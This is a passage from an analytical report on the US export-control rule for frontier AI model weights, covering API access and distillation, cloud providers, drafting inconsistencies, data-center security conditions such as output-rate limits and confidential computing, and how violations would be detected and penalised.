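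The difference would have affected few applications, since most companies from listed destinations could have used License Exception AIA instead of applying for a license. It would have mattered to a British company whose data center failed one of the security standards. Depending on which passage it followed, BIS would have presumed denial, presumed approval or started with no presumption. The regulation is the binding text, so the British company would have had a good argument against presumed denial. But BIS had discretion over licenses, and a company planning a large data center could not have counted on winning that argument.

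The result also depended on whether location or headquarters was used. For an Indian company's data center in London, the second passage in the preamble pointed to approval because the data center was in a listed destination, while the regulation pointed to denial. Section 742.6(b)(14) did not presume denial for an American company's office in Shanghai, because the company's headquarters were in the United States. BIS would almost certainly have refused a license anyway, since keeping weights out of China was a main purpose of the rule.

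### APIs and the problem of distillation

A user in Singapore who calls an American model through an API needs no license under the rule, and neither does the developer, because 4E091 covers only the model's weights and the user receives its outputs. This is also true if the model runs on a server in Singapore. The developer would have needed License Exception AIA or a license to put the weights on that server, but needs neither to answer requests.

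BIS deliberately left API access open, arguing that users around the world could benefit from advanced models through APIs and applications while the weights stayed in secure places. It told validated end users that it would restrict API access and the rental of chips for running existing models at data centers abroad only if it did the same in the United States. Otherwise, foreign data centers would have lost business to American ones without any gain in security.

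The strongest objection is that a customer with API access can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the outputs, a method called distillation. A control on weights cannot prevent this, because the original weights never move. If distillation works well enough, a company that could not lawfully receive a model might build something close to it.

In 2025 and 2026, American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Outsiders can't easily check these accusations, because the best evidence is usually in the developer's records of its own customers. Similar answers from two models are weak evidence of distillation, since the public web, which most developers train on, contains a lot of AI-written text. It is therefore reasonable to believe that distillation happened, but hard to say how much it contributed to any particular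 model.

BIS partly addressed this in its rule on synthetic data, under which a model distilled from a covered one could also be covered. If the Singapore user's company had trained such a model abroad on Nvidia chips, the foreign direct product rule would have made the model's weights subject to US law. Sending those weights to another country could then have required a license, even though the API access did not.

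The provision would have done little against a determined rival. It depended on the rival to report honestly how it had trained its model, and the rival could have escaped the control by publishing the weights. Chinese developers publish many of their best models, so the provision would have missed some of the companies that most worried American developers.

A better reply to the objection is that someone who steals weights has the whole model at once, whereas someone who distills it still needs chips, data and skilled staff to train a new one. Another is that the new model may copy the original unevenly. The gap between Kimi K3's scores on popular benchmarks and its results in the British cyber test is what one would expect if distillation transferred common skills better than rare and dangerous ones. However, nobody has established that Moonshot AI used distillation.

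An API provider can also respond to abuse by limiting the number of requests, looking for suspicious patterns and closing accounts, which it can't do once the weights have been stolen. A rival is harder to catch if it spreads its requests over many accounts or buys access through intermediaries, but collecting the data then takes longer and costs more. Ending API access for most of the world would have stopped more distillation but also given foreign customers a strong reason to switch to Chinese models.

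These replies support BIS's decision to leave APIs open, but they don't support requiring so little of API providers. The rule did not require a lab that served its model from the United States to identify its customers or watch for distillation, though its conditions for storing weights abroad included monitoring usage and limiting output. BIS could have required API providers to monitor for distillation without blocking anyone's access.

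### Cloud providers

A foreign company can also obtain a covered model by training one on rented chips. If the chip provider is in the United States, giving the finished weights to a local customer is not an export. The customer could then send the weights to its parent company abroad without a license.

BIS added "red flag 28" to its guidance for exporters. A red flag is a circumstance that should lead an exporter to ask questions before going ahead. This one applied when a cloud provider helped train a covered model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed destinations. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for any required license or tell the customer to do so. BIS warned that a provider might otherwise have aided and abetted a violation.

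For example, an American cloud company might train a model for the California subsidiary of an Indian software company. BIS did not forbid the training, and the subsidiary could have kept the weights in California. But the subsidiary would have needed a license to send them to Bangalore, so the cloud company should have asked what it planned to do with them. The cloud company could have estimated from its own records whether the training would reach 10^26 operations, but it would have had a harder time finding out whether the subsidiary was telling the truth about its plans.

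The preamble describes the red flag more narrowly than the guidance itself, referring to American providers and to customers that are US subsidiaries of foreign companies. The guidance also covered customers that dealt with the provider directly from abroad, and extended to "other computing products or services". Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, described the red flag the same way as the preamble. Hogan Lovells reversed the roles, describing the foreign-owned subsidiary as the cloud provider instead of the customer. A provider that relied on either firm's summary could have missed customers it needed to question.

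BIS set firmer limits on data centers that received chips as validated end users. Without permission, they could not train a covered model "in whole or in part" outside the listed destinations, or rent out chips to train one for a company headquartered outside them. An American cloud company with validated status could therefore have run a covered model in Abu Dhabi, but could not have trained one there without permission, even if it did part of the training in Texas.

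Validated end users could fine-tune a covered model, as long as this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. For large models, this allowance could exceed the threshold for a new covered model. For Grok-3, it would be 1.15 × 10^26 operations, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the original training. As developers devoted more of their computing to later training, a company could have done a lot of valuable work in the Gulf under this rule.

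Validated end users also faced a storage limit that License Exception AIA did not include. Outside the listed destinations, they could store covered weights only in facilities that a company from a listed destination owned or operated. An American lab renting space in an Emirati company's data center might have met the terms of the exception, but the Emirati company could not have stored the weights there if it was a validated end user and ran the facility itself.

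BIS later took a stricter approach to rented computing. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said the November 2026 rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement applies whether or not the customer trains a covered model. In 2025, BIS had asked American cloud providers to work out what a customer was training and where the weights would go, which is much harder to verify.

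### Where the text disagreed with itself

In several places, the preamble and the regulation would have led an exporter to different answers. The table gives the main ones for weights.

| Question | Preamble | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Which applications faced presumed denial? | All of them, or those for destinations not on the list | Those for end users with a headquarters or ultimate parent outside the listed destinations |
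| Could a British company with an Indian parent use License Exception AIA? | No | Apparently yes, because a headquarters in a listed destination was enough |
| Which employees did the deemed-export exemption cover? | Anyone employed by a qualifying company | Only "permanent regular employees" |
| Which cloud customers raised red flag 28? | US subsidiaries of companies from outside the listed destinations | Any customer with a headquarters or ultimate parent outside the listed destinations |
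| What was the review policy for weights made abroad? | The same as for other covered weights | A cross-reference to the policy for chips |

The regulation probably allowed a British company with an Indian parent because of a drafting mistake. For chips, License Exception AIA required both a company's headquarters and its ultimate parent to be in the listed destinations, but for weights the regulation required only one of them to be. This wording was useful because it allowed an American company's Emirati subsidiary, which might have its own headquarters in Abu Dhabi. But it also allowed a British company with a parent in India, or even China. The preamble clearly rules out such companies, although read literally it would also rule out the Emirati subsidiary.

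Some cross-references led to the wrong provision. The foreign direct product rule for weights refers to section 742.6(b)(10) for the review policy, but the relevant part of that section covers chips and sets quotas by computing power, which weights do not have. A French developer that followed this reference would have found no usable policy for its weights. The policy for weights is in (b)(14), though the preamble places the presumption of denial in (a)(12).

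License Exception AIA has similar errors. It refers to a notification described in paragraph (b)(4), but there is no paragraph (b)(4). The heading of paragraph (b) limits the paperwork to chips and related software and technology. However, a later definition includes the owner of weights, and BIS said in the preamble that it expected exporters of weights to tell recipients the ECCN. BIS amended the exception the day after publishing it, but the eCFR still showed the reference to (b)(4) in August 2026.

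Despite these contradictions, an exporter could be fairly sure that a transfer abroad required a license or an exception, because section 742.6(a)(13) was clear. It was unclear who could use the exception and how likely a license application was to succeed. A careful company would have taken the stricter reading of each provision, told the recipient the ECCN in any case, and asked BIS for an advisory opinion before relying on a permission that appeared only in the regulation or only in the preamble. This would have meant little more than extra paperwork for an American lab copying weights to London, but a British company with an Indian parent would have had to do without the weights until BIS replied.

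## Securing the places where weights were stored

An American lab could copy covered weights to its data center in London under License Exception AIA only if the data center met three sets of conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote these conditions for validated end users, in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the EAR, but the exception also applied them to facilities without that status. Paragraph 14 deals with the building and its computer systems, paragraph 15 with access to the weights, and paragraph 18 with staff.

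BIS wrote few of the standards itself and mostly referred to other government documents, so a company needed half a dozen manuals to find out what it had to do. A company that rented its space also depended on others to meet the standards. A lab might control the software that served its model, while a landlord hired the guards and a cloud company ran the servers. When a data center applied for validated status, BIS required assurances from the other companies involved. The exception had no such procedure, so the lab would have had to get the assurances by contract.

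### The building and its systems

Paragraph 14 starts from NIST 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalog of security measures, or controls. FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services for government use, selects controls from this catalog for three levels of sensitivity. BIS required the strictest level, FedRAMP High, and also listed nine controls by number, including round-the-clock guards at the entrances, a center that monitors for attacks, and tests in which people try to get into the building.

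An accredited outside assessor had to certify every year that the data center met the NIST requirements, but the data center did not need FedRAMP approval itself. The assessor had to have previously taken a cloud company through certification at the High level. A large American cloud company would already have known such firms, while a foreign data center that had never served the US government would have had to find one and start from the beginning.

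The yearly certificate covered only the NIST requirements. No outside assessor had to check the output limits in paragraph 15 or the specific staff rules in paragraph 18. This was a weakness because companies would probably have made the most mistakes with the output limits, which were the least familiar condition.

BIS also told companies to classify weights, along with proprietary training techniques, as "high" for confidentiality, integrity and availability. In federal practice, a "high" rating means that disclosing the information, altering it or making it unavailable would cause severe harm. Confidentiality and availability can conflict. A company that wants a model to stay available usually keeps a backup at another site, which gives thieves another copy to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, noted that commercial models usually have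 to be available online, which limits how far their developers can isolate them.

Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either guards patrolling at all hours or perimeter sensors that would bring a response within 15 minutes. The building had to follow three sections of a Defense Department standard for rooms where people handle classified intelligence. The company also needed hardware and software to detect tampering, and an analysis of likely threats. It had to have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, but BIS did not explain what the company should do if the host country's police arrived with a lawful order.

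### Access to the weights

Paragraph 15 required companies to follow every best practice in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, an information sheet from the National Security Agency. They also had to take the actions that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends for each security goal the sheet refers to. Both agencies had written these documents as advice, which usually leaves room for judgment, so a company could easily have disagreed with BIS about whether it had followed all of it.

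Companies also had to keep records of how people used their systems, including any use of outside APIs and fine-tuning tools. BIS then added three requirements that applied only to 4E091 weights:

- The company had to store the weights on dedicated devices, which no other organization used or kept data on.
- For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, the company had to work out how much information the interface needed to send, monitor the flow and enforce a limit.
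- If an interface could send enough data to extract the weights in six months or less, it had to give access only through a "narrow, well-defined API".

Read literally, the requirement for dedicated devices would forbid companies from serving commercial models, because a server that holds the weights also receives customers' prompts, which are other organizations' data. BIS expected companies to serve models from these sites, so it cannot have meant to forbid this. It more likely meant that a cloud company should not put a lab's weights on a machine where another customer runs its own software or stores its files.

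The term "interface" was broad enough to cover a public chatbot, an engineer's remote login, a backup system and a tool for copying files between data centers. A lab would first have had to find all its interfaces, including old, forgotten ones.

### The six-month test

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, and the developer stores each one in two bytes. The file is then two terabytes. Six months is about 1.577 × 10^7 seconds, so the rate at which the whole file could leave in that time is:

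2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 1.577 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

This is 127 kilobytes (about one megabit) a second, slower than most home internet connections. The stricter rule applied to any interface allowed to send data at that rate or faster.

A large commercial service would have exceeded this rate. If 10,000 people use a model at once and each receives 400 bytes a second, or roughly 100 tokens, the service sends out four megabytes a second and would send two terabytes in less than six days. It could have had only about 317 simultaneous users before the stricter rule applied. A larger model would have raised the limit, but a service with 10,000 users would have avoided the stricter rule only if the model's weights exceeded 63 terabytes.

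The stricter rule would have changed little for those users, because they already send text to a chatbot and get text back through a narrow interface. The developer would still have had to review the interface and secure it against attempts to extract the model.

The rule would have affected the company's own engineers more. An engineer debugging a model may be used to opening the weight files directly, over a connection much faster than 127 kilobytes a second. The company would have had to replace this direct access with tools that perform specific tasks without handing over the files. RAND considered this practical and recommended "copy-resistant interfaces" because most uses of weights do not need flexible access to all of them.

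Moving the weights lawfully would have been more awkward. A lab that updates its model in London and then copies it to Frankfurt wants to send two terabytes in minutes or hours, which fails the six-month test. Copying a whole model is also not much like running or fine-tuning one, which were the examples BIS gave of narrow APIs. The lab would presumably have had to build a transfer tool that could send weights only to approved facilities.

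BIS also did not say which version of the file to measure. If an attacker first quantizes the weights to half a byte each, the two-terabyte file shrinks to 500 gigabytes, and the rate needed to copy it out in six months falls to about 32 kilobytes a second. The quantized model would be somewhat less accurate but probably still very useful. A cautious company would have based its limits on the smallest version worth stealing.

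### What the output limit could stop

The limit was meant to slow an attacker who has already reached the weights and needs to get them out, such as an employee or a hacker who controls a server. The attacker might hide pieces of the file in ordinary traffic, for example by disguising them as answers to customers. A slow connection makes the theft take longer, which gives the company more time to notice it. RAND similarly said that the size of frontier models makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent.

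At 400 bytes a second, an attacker with a single account would need 158 years to receive two terabytes. An attacker who could use one percent of the traffic in the service with 10,000 users would get the whole file out in about 19 months, and ten percent would reduce that to 58 days. A popular service has too much legitimate traffic for a simple cap to offer much protection, so it needs monitoring that can tell real answers from disguised weights.

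The test also applied to each interface separately. If a company had five interfaces, each slow enough that extracting the weights would take seven months, none would have been subject to the stricter rule. But an attacker using all five at once could have extracted the weights in about six weeks. BIS could have fixed this by applying the test to the total traffic leaving a facility.

An output limit does not stop a person from walking out with a copy, since two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive. The guards and staff checks had to address that risk.

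The rate limit would also have done little to prevent distillation. A billion tokens of a model's answers take up roughly four gigabytes, which an interface limited to 127 kilobytes per second could send in under nine hours. BIS told companies to secure their APIs against "model extraction attacks", a term researchers also use for distillation, so paragraph 15 may have required companies to watch for it.

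When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced a measure of this kind, with preliminary limits on outbound traffic from the environments that hold its weights. At least one leading developer therefore thought the approach was worth trying even without a rule in force. Limiting traffic from a whole environment also avoids the problem of traffic adding up across several interfaces.

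### Vetting staff

Paragraph 18 required a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data center or its systems, and set specific rules for people who could enter the building without an escort. People on US sanctions lists "should be excluded from consideration". So should anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country, or for an organization on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need special licenses to receive US goods. People who had worked for other companies based in Macau or a D:5 country needed additional checks on their continuing ties.

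These rules depended on a person's job history rather than their nationality. A Chinese citizen who had worked only for American companies could have entered alone. Even an American could not have done so after working for Huawei, which is on the Entity List. BIS set no time limit, so a summer job 20 years earlier would have counted. Service in the Iranian army would also have disqualified a person, even if they had been conscripted.

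The exclusions make sense as a precaution against recruitment by a foreign government, but they covered only physical access. An engineer who controlled the servers remotely fell under the general vetting plan, whose details BIS left to the company. That engineer could have been better able to copy the weights than most people allowed into the building.

BIS also required a program, based on a CISA guide, to detect and manage insider threats. Such programs look for signs that an employee may be stealing information or acting under pressure. BIS wrote that the requirements of paragraph 18 were "in addition to" those of paragraph 13, which concerns foreign ownership and influence, but it did not list paragraph 13 in License Exception AIA. A lab using the exception could reasonably have concluded that paragraph 13 did not apply.

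### How the conditions compare with RAND's security levels

RAND's report gave developers and officials a common way to describe how well a company protects its weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff members of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The researchers collected ways to steal weights, looked for evidence that attackers had used them, and asked experts how feasible each would be for different attackers. They identified 38 distinct methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

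RAND then defined five security levels. A company at Security Level 1 (SL1) can stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop most professional hackers working opportunistically. SL3 is meant to withstand criminal groups and insiders, SL4 the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and SL5 those states' top-priority operations.

BIS did not refer to these levels, and its conditions are probably closest to SL3, though they do not match any level exactly. The narrow API resembles the copy-resistant interfaces that RAND placed at SL3, and the insider program and staff checks address threats at that level. For SL4 and SL5, RAND strongly recommended confidential computing, which protects weights while a chip is using them, but BIS did not require it. Some of BIS's physical requirements were very strict, but guards would not have stopped an attacker working over the internet.

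If the conditions amounted to roughly SL3, they would have stopped many thieves but might not have stopped a determined operation by China, one of BIS's main concerns. BIS presumably could not have demanded much more within a year, and stronger protection may require hardware and methods that developers are still working on.

Developers say little in public about which level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier labs had nearly finished SL2 and were moving toward SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. The speaker acknowledged that no lab had said so publicly. If the estimate is roughly right for 2025, many labs would have needed better security to use the exception.

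Protecting the weights also leaves unprotected much of what a rival would want. In a later report, RAND extended its levels to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. BIS included proprietary training techniques in the information a facility had to protect, but the six-month test cannot work for them, because an engineer can explain an important idea in a few sentences.

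### Confidential computing

Encryption can protect weights stored on a disk or sent over a network. But the chip needs the decrypted weights to run the model, and someone who controls the machine may be able to copy them from its memory. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area that the operating system, administrators and people with physical access to the machine cannot read. It decrypts and uses the weights inside this area, then encrypts the results before sending them out.

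Jang (2025), a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, recommended the method to the Commerce Department in *American AI Exports Program Comments*, about a month before BIS's original deadline for complying with the storage conditions. Jang argued that it would be especially useful abroad, where a local operator or government might control the building. The protection does not depend on trusting the cloud company's employees or on the host country's laws.

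Ordinary processors have offered versions of confidential computing for years, but AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs) and other specialized chips. If the protected area covers only the ordinary processor, an attacker can still read the weights from the GPU's memory. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with its own protected area, a feature that shipped in July 2023 and became generally available in 2024. According to Jang, the H100 could not yet support large training runs at full performance with the feature on, though Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were better at this.

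A London data center with suitable chips could therefore have used confidential computing to run a model by the end of 2025. For chips without the feature, Jang describes a workaround from a June 2025 paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). The workaround connects a protected area on the ordinary processor to an unprotected AI chip. The two companies acknowledged that it "is not airtight".

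OpenAI and Google DeepMind also wanted this kind of protection. In May 2024, OpenAI called for weights to stay encrypted until they reached the GPU. Google DeepMind's safety framework from the same month included confidential computing among the measures for its most capable models, at roughly SL5. At that level, even several people working together would generally be unable to access the weights. Both documents described goals, so they are weak evidence of what either company had installed.

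Confidential computing would have helped companies meet the tampering requirement in paragraph 14 and reduced the danger from administrators. Companies would still have needed the output limits, because an attacker who finds a flaw in the software running inside the protected area can use that software to send the weights out. BIS also offered no relief from the staff rules to companies that used confidential computing, so a company would have had to exclude a former Huawei employee from the building even if nobody there could read the weights.

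BIS may have left out confidential computing partly because it had no suitable standard to cite. It built its list from existing government documents, and according to Jang, the relevant NIST publications covered only ordinary processors. There was no international standard for confidential computing on AI chips either. A requirement without a standard would have left each company to decide how much protection was enough.

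### What was routine and what was new

Large American cloud companies already did much of what BIS required, especially for services they sold to the US government. The table gives a rough assessment of what they would have had to change at a foreign site.

| Condition | Already routine? | Likely extra work abroad |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High controls | Yes, for services to US agencies | Bringing each site up to the standard and having it assessed every year |
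| Physical security | Mostly | Checking the building against the Defense Department standard |
| Usage records | Yes | Covering fine-tuning and outside APIs |
| Dedicated devices | Available to customers who paid for them | Sharing less hardware between customers |
| Limits on every interface | No | Finding and measuring every route to the weights, then redesigning some of them |
| Staff vetting | Partly | Checking job histories against BIS's exclusions |
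| Insider-threat program | Common among government contractors | Extending it to local staff |

The interface limits would probably have been the hardest condition, because a company could not buy them from a supplier or copy them from its government services. Cloud companies routinely limit traffic, but usually to control costs or stop abuse. BIS wanted limits based on the size of a particular file and the legitimate purpose of each interface. Every new tool for engineers and every change that increased an interface's output would have needed a review.

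BIS published no estimate of what the security would cost. It estimated only the paperwork, such as an average of 1.5 hours for a submission under a license exception, and expected about 800 more submissions of all kinds. A developer of a covered model could probably have afforded the security. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and most covered models would have been larger than GPT-4. A small European data center that hoped to host such a model would have found the security harder to afford, since it had fewer customers to share the cost.

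### Gaps in the conditions

BIS set no matching conditions for weights stored inside the United States. A lab could therefore have kept a model in Texas under ordinary commercial security, while an accredited assessor checked the security of its London copy and every interface to that copy was limited. A hacker would have had more reason to attack the Texas site. The American site would often have been more exposed anyway, because most of the lab's researchers worked with the weights there.

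There are reasons to require stricter security for weights stored abroad. A foreign government can enter a data center on its territory or pressure the people who work there. BIS was also writing an export rule, and a company that stores weights in the United States is not exporting them. But these reasons do not justify having no domestic standard, since most of the conditions dealt with threats that exist in any country.

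Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined how the United States could fill this gap. They found that some developers had made voluntary security commitments, but that inconsistent approaches and competitive pressure raised doubts about whether these were enough. They compared four options:

- Congress could require security standards for developers of high-risk models, with inspections and penalties.
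- The government could extend FedRAMP to AI developers that want to sell to federal agencies.
- The industry could run its own certification program.
- Developers could continue to regulate themselves, with more help from the government.

Mitch and colleagues expected the first option to be the most secure and the most burdensome. The FedRAMP option is closest to what BIS did, because it relies on similar assessors and makes security a condition of getting something the company wants. It would not cover a developer that did not sell to the government, just as BIS's conditions did not cover a developer that kept its weights in the United States.

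Companies had until January 15, 2026, to meet the storage conditions, eight months after the license requirement was due to begin. During those eight months, a lab could apparently have used License Exception AIA to send weights to a data center that met none of the conditions. The exception did not say whether the lab had to remove the weights if the data center then missed the deadline.

A lab could also have copied weights abroad before the license requirement began on May 15, 2025. For example, xAI could have copied Grok-3 to London in March without a license. Keeping it there afterward would not have been a new export, so the exception and its conditions would arguably never have applied to that copy. This would have worked only for models that already existed, since each new version would have required another transfer. Validated end users had less freedom to do this, because in paragraph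 8 BIS restricted where they could "store or transfer" covered weights.

BIS was also inconsistent about which foreign sites needed the protection. The preamble's remark about higher-risk destinations conflicts with the exception's text in the eCFR and with a later passage of the preamble, where BIS said exporters could not use the exception unless the recipient had the security measures in place.

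Paragraph 8 is closer to the remark about higher-risk destinations, since its wording suggests that validated end users had to meet the storage conditions only at facilities outside the listed destinations. This would not have helped them much, because paragraph 14 separately applied to their data centers in general. The exception had no wording like paragraph 8's, so a lab relying on it would have had to give a data center in Canada the same guards, yearly assessment and staff checks as one in Abu Dhabi.

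## Finding, proving and punishing a violation

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have learned of most transfers of covered weights only if a company told it or an investigator already had a reason to ask. The rule gave BIS several sources of information, but BIS designed most of them to track chips.

### What BIS could have seen

| Source | Who supplied it | What BIS would have learned about weights |
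|---|---|---|
| License application | Companies that could not use License Exception AIA | The recipient, destination and intended use, before the transfer |
| Classification request | Developers that wanted BIS to confirm an exemption | That the model existed, and why its developer thought it exempt |
| Records kept for five years | Companies using the exception, and validated end users | Whatever the records contained, once BIS asked for them |
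| Yearly security certificate | Data centers storing weights under the rule's conditions | Whether the site met the NIST requirements |
| Half-yearly reports | Validated end users | Nothing directly, since the reports covered chips and, for some data centers, customers |
| Notice of a failure | Validated end users | That a data center had stopped meeting a condition |
| On-site review | Validated end users and their suppliers | The state of the site and its records on the day of the visit |

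License applications would have given BIS the most information, but it would have received few of them, because companies that could use the exception didn't need to apply and those facing a presumption of denial were unlikely to get a license. Developers also didn't have to ask BIS to classify their models, because they could do it themselves.

Labs using the exception did not have to notify BIS routinely, because the reporting duties in the eCFR text covered only chips. A lab could have copied one model to 20 data centers without sending BIS a form. The lab had to keep records, and each data center had to have its security certificate ready, but BIS would have needed to know which company to ask for them.

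Export filings would not have helped investigators find transfers of weights over a network. Exporters of goods usually file shipment details electronically with the government, which gives investigators a database to search. But the Census Bureau's rules for those filings exclude electronic transmissions, so a lab would have filed nothing for such a transfer.

Validated end users also had to report twice a year on their stock of eligible items and when those items arrived. Data centers approved for a single country had to list their customers as well. An analyst could have used these lists to look for companies that might be training large models. But the reports did not have to cover which models a data center stored or how many copies it held.

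BIS also required validated end users to report stolen, lost or tampered-with chip shipments within 30 days, but it set no such deadline for stolen weights. A validated end user might still have had to report a theft of weights under its general duty to tell BIS when it failed a condition. The rule placed no such duty on a lab using the exception at any other data center, even if the lab knew that someone had copied its model.

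BIS would then have had to rely on tips, intelligence and companies reporting their own violations. It encourages such reports by offering lower penalties, and software companies have come forward before. In 2014 Wind River Systems, a software company owned by Intel, paid $750,000 after telling BIS that it had exported encryption software without the required licenses.

### Why weights are harder to police than chips

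A chip smuggler has to buy the chips and ship them across a border. This leaves a trail of invoices, serial numbers and shipping papers, and customs officers can inspect the shipment. Someone with access to a model's weights can send them from Texas to Shanghai over an encrypted connection without going through customs.

The owner may not notice either, because the original file is still there. According to prosecutors, Google engineer Linwei Ding began uploading confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Google did not detect suspicious uploads until December 2023. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files Ding copied were much smaller than a frontier model, so monitoring outbound traffic would be more likely to catch a theft of weights.

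BIS can count chips, and it required validated end users to account for those they installed, including any they lost, damaged or resold. It also asked applicants for single-country approval to explain how they would verify that their chips had not left the country, and suggested using "ping times to nearby secure servers". A quick reply shows that a chip is within a certain distance, because signals take time to travel. The same test on a model's weights would show only that one copy was in the right place, and other copies could be elsewhere.

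A developer can do little after its model weights leak. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people had already copied them widely. Meta learned of the leak because it was public. A government or company that obtained weights secretly would have good reason to keep them secret, and the rule would still have applied to those weights.

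### What a case would have had to prove

To impose even a civil penalty, BIS would have had to establish four things:

- The developer had trained the model with at least 10^26 operations, and no exemption applied.
- The weights were unpublished at the time of the transfer.
- US law reached the weights.
- Someone had exported, reexported, transferred or released them without a license or a valid exception.

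The developer's training logs would have been the best evidence of the number of operations. Investigators could have made a rough check from a cloud company's bills. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the format commonly used for training, and developers typically achieve less than half of that. If 20,000 H100s run at 40 percent of their maximum, they perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the threshold of 10^26 in about 145 days. At 30 percent, the same chips perform only 7.5 × 10^25 operations in that time, and the model is not covered. Bills alone could therefore have proved a case against a developer far above the threshold, but not against one close to it.

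The exemption for weaker closed models would have caused more disputes, because BIS might have lacked an official number for rebutting a defendant's estimate of the limit.

Showing that weights were unpublished would usually have been easy, since an investigator can search for public copies. However, someone who exported weights after a leak could have argued that the leak had made them "published" and ended the control. This argument would not have excused anyone who sent the weights abroad before they became public.

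Jurisdiction was simple to establish for weights trained in the United States. For a foreign model, BIS would have needed to know which chips the developer had used and whether US law covered them, and the purchase records might all have been abroad.

The transfer would probably have been the hardest part to prove. The evidence would have been in access logs, network records and messages, most of them held by the company under investigation or its cloud provider. A copy recovered abroad would have been much stronger evidence, because investigators can compare its weights with the original's. Light fine-tuning or quantization changes the weights but usually leaves them close enough to recognize. If the suspect offered only API access to the model, investigators would have had to compare outputs, and similar outputs can also result from distillation.

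Developers can make copies of a model easier to trace by watermarking them, which means hiding an identifying mark in each one. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the developer can tell which customer's copy was leaked. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a quantized model that closely resembled the work of Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and said the copy was watermarked. BIS did not require watermarks, although they would have given investigators evidence that did not depend on the suspect's records.

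For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant acted willfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The contradictions between the preamble and the regulation would have helped a defendant. A British company with an Indian parent, for example, could have pointed to the text that apparently let it receive weights under the exception. Civil penalties generally do not require proof of intent, so the company could still have been fined if it misread the rule.

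Prosecutors have won cases over intangible technology. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, of violating the separate law on arms exports. Roth had given Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to data from an Air Force drone project. A university export control officer had warned him, which helped the government show that he knew the law applied. A similar warning from a lab's lawyers could have been important evidence in a case about weights.

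### The penalties

The U.S. Code's *Penalties* provision for export controls makes it unlawful to attempt a violation, conspire to commit one or help someone else commit one. It also prohibits making false statements to the government and failing to keep required records. In a case about weights, BIS could therefore have punished a missing or falsified record without proving that the weights had left the country.

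An individual who willfully violates the controls can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. A company can face the same fine. The court must also order a convicted defendant to forfeit property used in the violation, the proceeds, and the exported technology. Forfeiting model weights would remove only the copies that the government could find.

The Commerce Department can impose civil penalties after a hearing. The maximum fine for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed amount at $300,000, and inflation adjustments have raised it to $374,474 (eCFR, *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*). That figure took effect on January 15, 2025, and applies until the next adjustment (eCFR, *Effective date of adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*). There was no adjustment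 in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented publication of the October 2025 price data that the calculation requires (Baker McKenzie, *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*, 2026).

Basing a penalty on the transaction value works well for goods with a price. In February 2026, BIS announced a penalty of about $252 million against Applied Materials, twice the value of the chip manufacturing equipment the company had sent to China's largest chipmaker without licenses.

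A lab that copies a model to its own foreign data center doesn't charge anyone for it, so the lab could argue that the transaction had no value and that the fixed maximum applied. Even 100 violations would then bring a fine of at most $37.4 million. But BIS's penalty guidelines let it consider an item's market value, or the benefit to the violator, when it can't determine a transaction value in the usual way. If BIS valued a model at $200 million, the maximum for one transfer would be $400 million. The lab would surely dispute the valuation, since developers rarely sell the weights of their best models.

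The Commerce Department can also revoke a company's licenses or prohibit it from exporting controlled items. This could be worse than a fine for a cloud company that needs to ship chips and software to data centers around the world. The U.S. Code also lets the department act before a case is finished, by issuing temporary denial orders to prevent imminent violations and by seizing controlled items "in any form", which presumably includes a digital file.

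BIS would have had less power over a foreign developer with no American business. The law limits its investigations abroad, and they often need the host government's help. Its strongest threat would probably have been to cut off the developer's supply of chips. In the rule, BIS warned validated end users that they could lose their status, chip allocations or future licenses if they committed violations.

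### What the chip cases imply

The closest enforcement record comes from the chip controls. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, in which a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors alleged that others in the network had replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fake brand. The government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

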